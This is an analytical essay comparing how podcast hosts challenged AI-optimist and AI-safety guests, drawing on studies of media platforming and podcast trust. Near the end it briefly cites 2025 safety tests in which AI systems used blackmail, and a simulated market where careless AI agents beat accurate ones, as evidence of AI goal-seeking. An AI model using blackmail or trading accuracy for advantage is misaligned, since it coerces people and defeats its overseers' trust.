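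Hosts can also direct listeners to safety advocates by linking to their interviews. The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed Yudkowsky in February 2023 and later interviewed Verdon, so its regular listeners could hear both. The notes for the Verdon episode, *Why e/acc is Right with Beff Jezos*, link to a podcast with Yudkowsky under the heading "AI Safety Podcasts - The Decels". The episode's title sounds promotional, but its outline includes a six-minute section headed "Cancer Also Grows?", a blunter objection to growth as a goal than any Fridman made.

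## What the interviews have in common and where they differ

The Bankless interview with Verdon suggests that a host's stated opinion is a poor predictor of how hard the questions will be. The table compares stated opinion with other factors that might matter more.

| Interview | Host's declared view | Host's relevant expertise | Owner of the show | Opponent | How the main claims fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
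| Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy with Fridman, 2023 and 2024 | Hopeful about AI, but wants people to heed the risks | Computer scientist | Fridman | None | All seven pressed |
| Verdon with Fridman, 2023 | The same | Computer scientist | Fridman | None | Of ten, three pressed, three single challenges, four unchallenged |
| Andreessen with Thompson, 2023 | Generally agrees with Andreessen about AI | Technology business | Thompson | None | Single challenge on business strategy; Covid claims unchallenged |
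| Andreessen with Harbinger, 2023 | Promised listeners reassurance about AI | Little, by his own account | Harbinger | None | Single challenge on chess; history of "alignment" unchallenged |
| Andreessen with Harris, 2023 | Has warned about AI since 2016 | Knows the safety arguments well | Harris | Harris himself | Three pressed |
| Verdon and Leahy, 2024 | Moderator, not a party to the debate | Show about machine learning | Independent | Leahy | Pressed on banning technologies until he conceded |
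| Andreessen with Rogan, 2024 | Had endorsed Trump three weeks earlier | None in AI policy | Rogan | None | White House story unchallenged |
| Andreessen with Weiss, 2024 | Episode page presents his story as fact | Journalist | The Free Press, in which Andreessen had a small stake | None | No public challenge to him, but Weiss later asked Altman |
| Verdon and Buterin, 2026 | Moderator Lazzarin opposes an AI pause | Technology executive | a16z | Buterin | Ungraded |
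| Verdon with Hsu and Greer, 2026 | Hsu partly agrees with Verdon | Hsu is a physicist | Hsu | None | Of six, one pressed, two single challenges, three unchallenged |

The evidence behind the grades is uneven. The grade for Harris rests on an automatic summary, which may leave out unproductive exchanges, and the outline of the Buterin debate lists only topics. There are also too few interviews to separate causes that tend to occur together, such as Harris's fear of AI and his knowledge of the arguments about it. Pairs of interviews that differ in only one or two ways are more informative.

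### The host's sympathy

Fridman's interviews with Verdon and Yampolskiy are the best evidence that sympathy matters, because the show and format were the same. Fridman pressed Yampolskiy harder, but he also had far more time, and sympathy probably played a small part.

Comparing Hsu's interview with Verdon to Fridman's counts against this explanation. Hsu was openly closer to Verdon than Fridman was, yet he asked twice about people who can't accept humanity's disappearance. Fridman asked once whether Verdon feared that AI would replace humans, and accepted an answer about people augmenting themselves. Hsu was making a film that featured many safety advocates, so he had probably heard their objection many times.

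### The host's knowledge

Harbinger, who knew little about AI, accepted the legend of John Henry as an answer to Harris's chess example, whereas Harris kept Andreessen on the subject of danger. That fits the idea that an interviewer's knowledge matters, though Harris also felt more strongly about the danger. Thompson's interview is easier to interpret because he was sympathetic to Andreessen throughout, yet he challenged him on Amazon, which he knew well, and did not challenge his claims about masks.

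Fridman, who isn't a physicist, challenged the central claim of e/acc by objecting to reducing human life to an equation. Hsu, a physicist, didn't raise this objection. A physicist who finds the energy standard natural may be less likely to question it.

Fridman could have avoided his failure over the executive order by reading one document, which was two months old. He did not need expertise. Poynter (2016), advising television interviewers on how to check facts live, assumes they will be "very, very prepared". It also tells them to say clearly and briefly that a claim is false, because a distracted viewer may otherwise hear the claim repeated and take it for news.

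Podcast hosts can correct a guest's factual errors more easily than live interviewers can, because most shows come out some time after the recording. Somebody could check the guest's statements before release and add a spoken correction, or a note in the transcript, without interrupting anyone.

### The owner's interest

Andreessen's 2026 conversation with Michael Malice appeared on a16z's own show. The published topics don't include the loss of control over AI, which Harris had pressed Andreessen about on an independent show. A critic of a16z would expect the firm's show to leave this out, but Malice is an anarchist writer with no known interest in AI safety and may never have wanted to raise it.

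Weiss and Fridman fit the critic's argument less well. Andreessen told both of them his story about the Biden administration. He had invested in Weiss's company, and nobody has reported a similar tie to Fridman's show, yet Weiss, not Fridman, checked the story with Sam Altman.

### The format

Verdon debated Leahy five weeks after the Fridman interview came out, for about the same length of time. Leahy got him to concede that some technologies might deserve a ban, but Fridman got no comparable concession. This suggests that interviewers leave some claims unchallenged that a debate opponent would contest.

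An interview that includes a critic doesn't always have a chapter on the case for AI safety. Nathan Labenz was on the *Moment of Zen* panel with Verdon in both March and December 2023, but only the March outline has one.

A much larger study, *Audible reckoning* (2023) from the think tank Brookings, also suggests that the format can't explain everything. Researchers collected transcripts of 36,603 episodes from 79 popular American political podcasts and searched them for statements that the fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes had examined, and for phrases linked to false stories about Covid and the 2020 election. At least two people read each match. The researchers counted an episode if the host endorsed a false or unsupported claim, or let a guest make one without questioning it. The second part of that rule is nearly the same as an unchallenged claim, except that it covers only claims the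 researchers judged false or unsupported.

A search of 79 talk show series found 1,863 episodes with false or unsupported claims, about one in 20. Ten of the series produced more than 60% of these claims, and the search found none in 23 others. If the talk show format were mainly responsible, the claims would be spread more evenly.

The results also suggest that sympathy doesn't fully explain the pattern. Conservative shows spread far more of these claims than liberal shows did, but Ben Shapiro, a conservative, refuted false claims in nearly 50 episodes, more than any other host. In about 20 episodes, he corrected public figures on his own side.

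The one-in-20 figure is a minimum, because the method finds only claims that match a fact-check or a listed phrase. It would have missed Verdon's remark about registering GPUs unless a fact-checker had already checked a similar claim. The episodes studied also predate e/acc.

The Brookings findings on Covid are probably the ones that apply best to AI. Brookings found false or unsupported claims in one of every eight episodes it examined from the first two years of the pandemic. Party loyalty played a smaller role in these claims than in the election claims, and they often came from misunderstood science or studies that had not yet been peer-reviewed. A host who discusses thermodynamics or AI experiments with a confident guest can easily make the same kind of mistake.

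### What happens when a host objects

Most research on interviewing concerns politicians, so it applies to Verdon and Andreessen only by analogy. The most useful experiment is in Bolet and Foos's *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (2025). They edited a real Sky News interview with Tommy Robinson, a British far-right activist, into two versions of about two minutes each. One kept the journalist's objections, such as a request for the source of a false claim about immigrants and rape, and the other left them out. In 2022 they played 5,482 British adults either one of these versions or a weather report. They ran a similar test on 5,062 Australians, using an interview in which the journalist really hadn't challenged his guest.

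The unchallenged interview raised agreement with the activist's statements by 3 to 5 percentage points in both countries, compared with the weather report. The challenged version, which only the British heard, had no effect on agreement, so the journalist's objections cancelled the persuasion without turning listeners against Robinson's views.

Bolet and Foos also asked people to guess how much of the public agreed with Robinson. Those who heard the unchallenged version guessed 6 points higher than those who heard the weather, and those who heard the challenged version still guessed 2 points higher. A host who argues well with Verdon may therefore still make e/acc seem more popular than it is, which would suit his plans for hyperstition.

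Listeners agreed just as much whether an announcer said the clip came from Sky News or a YouTube channel. They may therefore give little weight to who broadcasts an interview, although the announcement was brief and easy to ignore.

These results come from short clips, and the researchers corrected the false claims straight afterwards, so they couldn't measure how long the effects last. The journalist also objected as soon as Robinson had spoken. When Verdon first claimed that markets select for safe AI, Fridman didn't object until 20 minutes later, and some listeners had probably forgotten the claim by then.

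Objecting to a guest can make audiences trust the host less and be less willing to return, which matters to a podcaster who depends on regular listeners. Vraga, Edgerly and colleagues (2012), in *The Correspondent, the Comic, and the Combatant*, showed 477 American students a four-minute programme about climate policy in which actors played the host and two experts. The facts were the same in every version, but the host was restrained, humorous or combative. On an eleven-point scale, students rated the restrained host's credibility at 6.0 and the combative host's at 3.3. They also found the combative version less informative and no more entertaining, and were less willing to watch it again.

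Vraga and colleagues kept the facts constant, though, so their combative host differed only in tone. Robinson's interviewer, by contrast, showed listeners that a claim lacked support. A host can ask for a source without being combative, as Fridman did when he asked Yampolskiy how prediction markets defined AGI.

A host may lose some trust by making a correction, even a useful one. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes a study in which corrections could change people's beliefs and still leave them more suspicious of the journalist. People were more likely to suspect an agenda when a journalist corrected a claim than when they confirmed one.

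*Dilemmas of Neutralism* (Clayman, 2002) describes the problem this creates for reporters, who are expected both to challenge guests and to seem neutral. When the television journalist Dan Rather pressed George H. W. Bush about the Iran-Contra scandal, critics accused Rather of acting like a prosecutor. Podcasters have more freedom. Harris could call his conversation with Andreessen a debate without giving anyone reason to complain that he took a side.

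Hostile questioning may even help the guest. Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025) summarises three experiments by David Clementson and Wenqing Zhao, in which interviewers from one political side accused politicians from the other of deception. In the first, the politician's supporters trusted him more after the accusation. In the third, viewers who thought a Fox News interviewer was more hostile had more trust in the Democrat he was questioning, whichever party they supported.

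The college concludes that politicians should welcome such treatment. A conference abstract, *Reaching across the aisle or feeding the base* (2023), which appears to describe the same experiments, is more cautious. It reports that in the second and third experiments, people trusted their own side's politician more whether or not the interviewer made the accusation. Neither account gives the number of participants.

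These effects depend on party loyalty, and most people who hear a podcast about AI probably don't feel they belong to a side. Verdon's followers do, so an aggressive host might raise Verdon's standing among them while doing little to inform other listeners.

### How far podcasts persuade

Edison Research surveyed 2,050 Americans aged 12 and over in January 2026 for The Infinite Dial, its annual survey. According to Net Influencer's *More than half of Americans now listen to podcasts monthly*, 58% had listened to or watched a podcast in the past month. Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* gives the survey's weekly figure as 45% and attributes much of the recent growth to video.

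Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* reports that 32% of American adults surveyed in August 2025 got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. Among people who got news this way, 23% trusted it more than other news, 23% less and 53% about the same. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to trust it more.

Axios' *Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (2023) reported that in an earlier Pew survey, 87% of people who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. The two findings are compatible, even though the earlier one seems to show greater trust, because someone can expect both podcasts and newspapers to be mostly accurate. However, both surveys asked about news, and few listeners would count a three-hour interview about physics and the future of civilization as news.

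Tech Policy Press' *Tracing the antiestablishment shift among podcasts and the role of platforms* suggests that people trust podcast hosts because they come to think of them as friends, even though the hosts don't know them, but notes that little research has tested what causes this trust. If this sense of friendship does create trust, listeners may take a familiar host's silence for agreement, which would make unchallenged claims more persuasive on a podcast than in an interview by a stranger.

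There is better evidence about people who follow creators on social media. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Depending on the group, those creators discussed politics mostly, occasionally or never. Gizmodo's *Non political creators have outsized influence on audiences politics study finds* gives the sample as 4,716 people and reports that creators who weren't mainly political had a surprisingly large effect. Huberman's show might work similarly, since most of his audience comes for health advice and doesn't expect an argument about AI.

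Ash, Galletta and colleagues analysed transcripts in *Joe Rogan Effect* and found that Rogan often spoke in support of Bernie Sanders until 2020 and moved towards Trump from 2021. They also studied exposure to the UFC, the mixed martial arts competition for which Rogan commentates. Until 2020, exposure increased voting in Democratic primaries in which Sanders ran, and afterwards in Republican primaries in which Trump ran. The effects were concentrated among young men.

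The change of direction is hard to explain as a general effect of watching fights. But the study measured exposure to the UFC, not to the podcast, and Trump has attended many UFC events.

These studies are about creators and hosts whom people follow for months or years. Verdon and Andreessen are guests, and most listeners hear them for only an afternoon. Nobody appears to have tested whether a single long interview changes what people think about AI.

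### What long interviews do well

Guests who feel comfortable sometimes admit things that hurt their case, which they might not do if they expected an attack. Andreessen told Thompson that he holds back some opinions for the sake of people who rely on him, and Yampolskiy told Fridman that he supports even unenforceable AI rules because they slow companies down.

Long interviews also make inconsistencies easier to find. Verdon refused to forecast the future in his interview with Fridman, but he also ranked tyranny above an AI takeover as a risk. He probably wouldn't have done both in a short television interview. Because Fridman publishes transcripts, readers can compare the two statements.

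Hostile questions often produce practised evasions, especially when time is short. According to Poynter, one of Donald Trump's replies when television hosts corrected him during his 2016 campaign was "All I know is what's on the internet". A few lines like that can get a guest through a six-minute slot, but they are harder to rely on for three hours. Leahy had time to keep asking until Verdon gave way.

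Challenging questions can also weaken the answers. Rosenzweig, in *The Relationship Between Challenging Questions and Persuasive Answers*, analysed American and British interviews with Nir Barkat when he was mayor of Jerusalem. Barkat's answers to challenging questions contained fewer features of persuasive speech than his other answers. The study examined only one politician's words and didn't test whether viewers found them less convincing, but it suggests that a guest who evades a question may be less persuasive.

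Transcripts help only if people read them, and audiences don't reliably penalize podcasts for mistakes. Brookings compared listeners' reviews of political podcasts with how often each podcast spread false or unsupported claims. The podcasts that did so most often tended to get more negative written reviews, but star ratings showed no clear pattern and averaged 4.36 out of 5.

### What a better-prepared host could have caught

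The hosts could have corrected several errors with an hour or two of reading. These include Verdon's statements about GPU registration and OpenAI's board, and Andreessen's about N95 masks and the history of the word "alignment". Guests would find a published document much harder to dispute than a host's opinion.

Hosts could have prepared some arguments with only a little thought. For example, Verdon's manifesto had been public for 17 months when Fridman interviewed him, so Fridman could have planned to ask why an unavoidable process needs a movement.

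Other claims could only be challenged well by someone who knew the subject and wanted to argue. A host who had learned the physics behind "exponentially more likely" the night before would have struggled to answer Verdon's first reply. When Verdon compared AI to tame wolves, Fridman had Hendrycks's argument in front of him, but Hendrycks was not there to defend it.

Safety advocates need expert opponents too, as Lumpenspace showed when he questioned the comparison of humans with ants.

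In some cases, the relevant evidence didn't exist yet. When Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI has no goals, the blackmail tests of 2025 hadn't been run. Verdon made his remark about wolves almost three years before the simulated market in which careless AI agents outcompeted accurate ones. At most, a host could have asked what evidence would change the guest's mind, which would have given later researchers and listeners something to check.

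Checking Andreessen's story about the White House required a reporter, because if he had refused to name the officials, someone would have had to call the other people in the room. Klein made some progress by questioning Ben Buchanan, but Andreessen and Horowitz are still the only known witnesses to the threat to classify mathematics.
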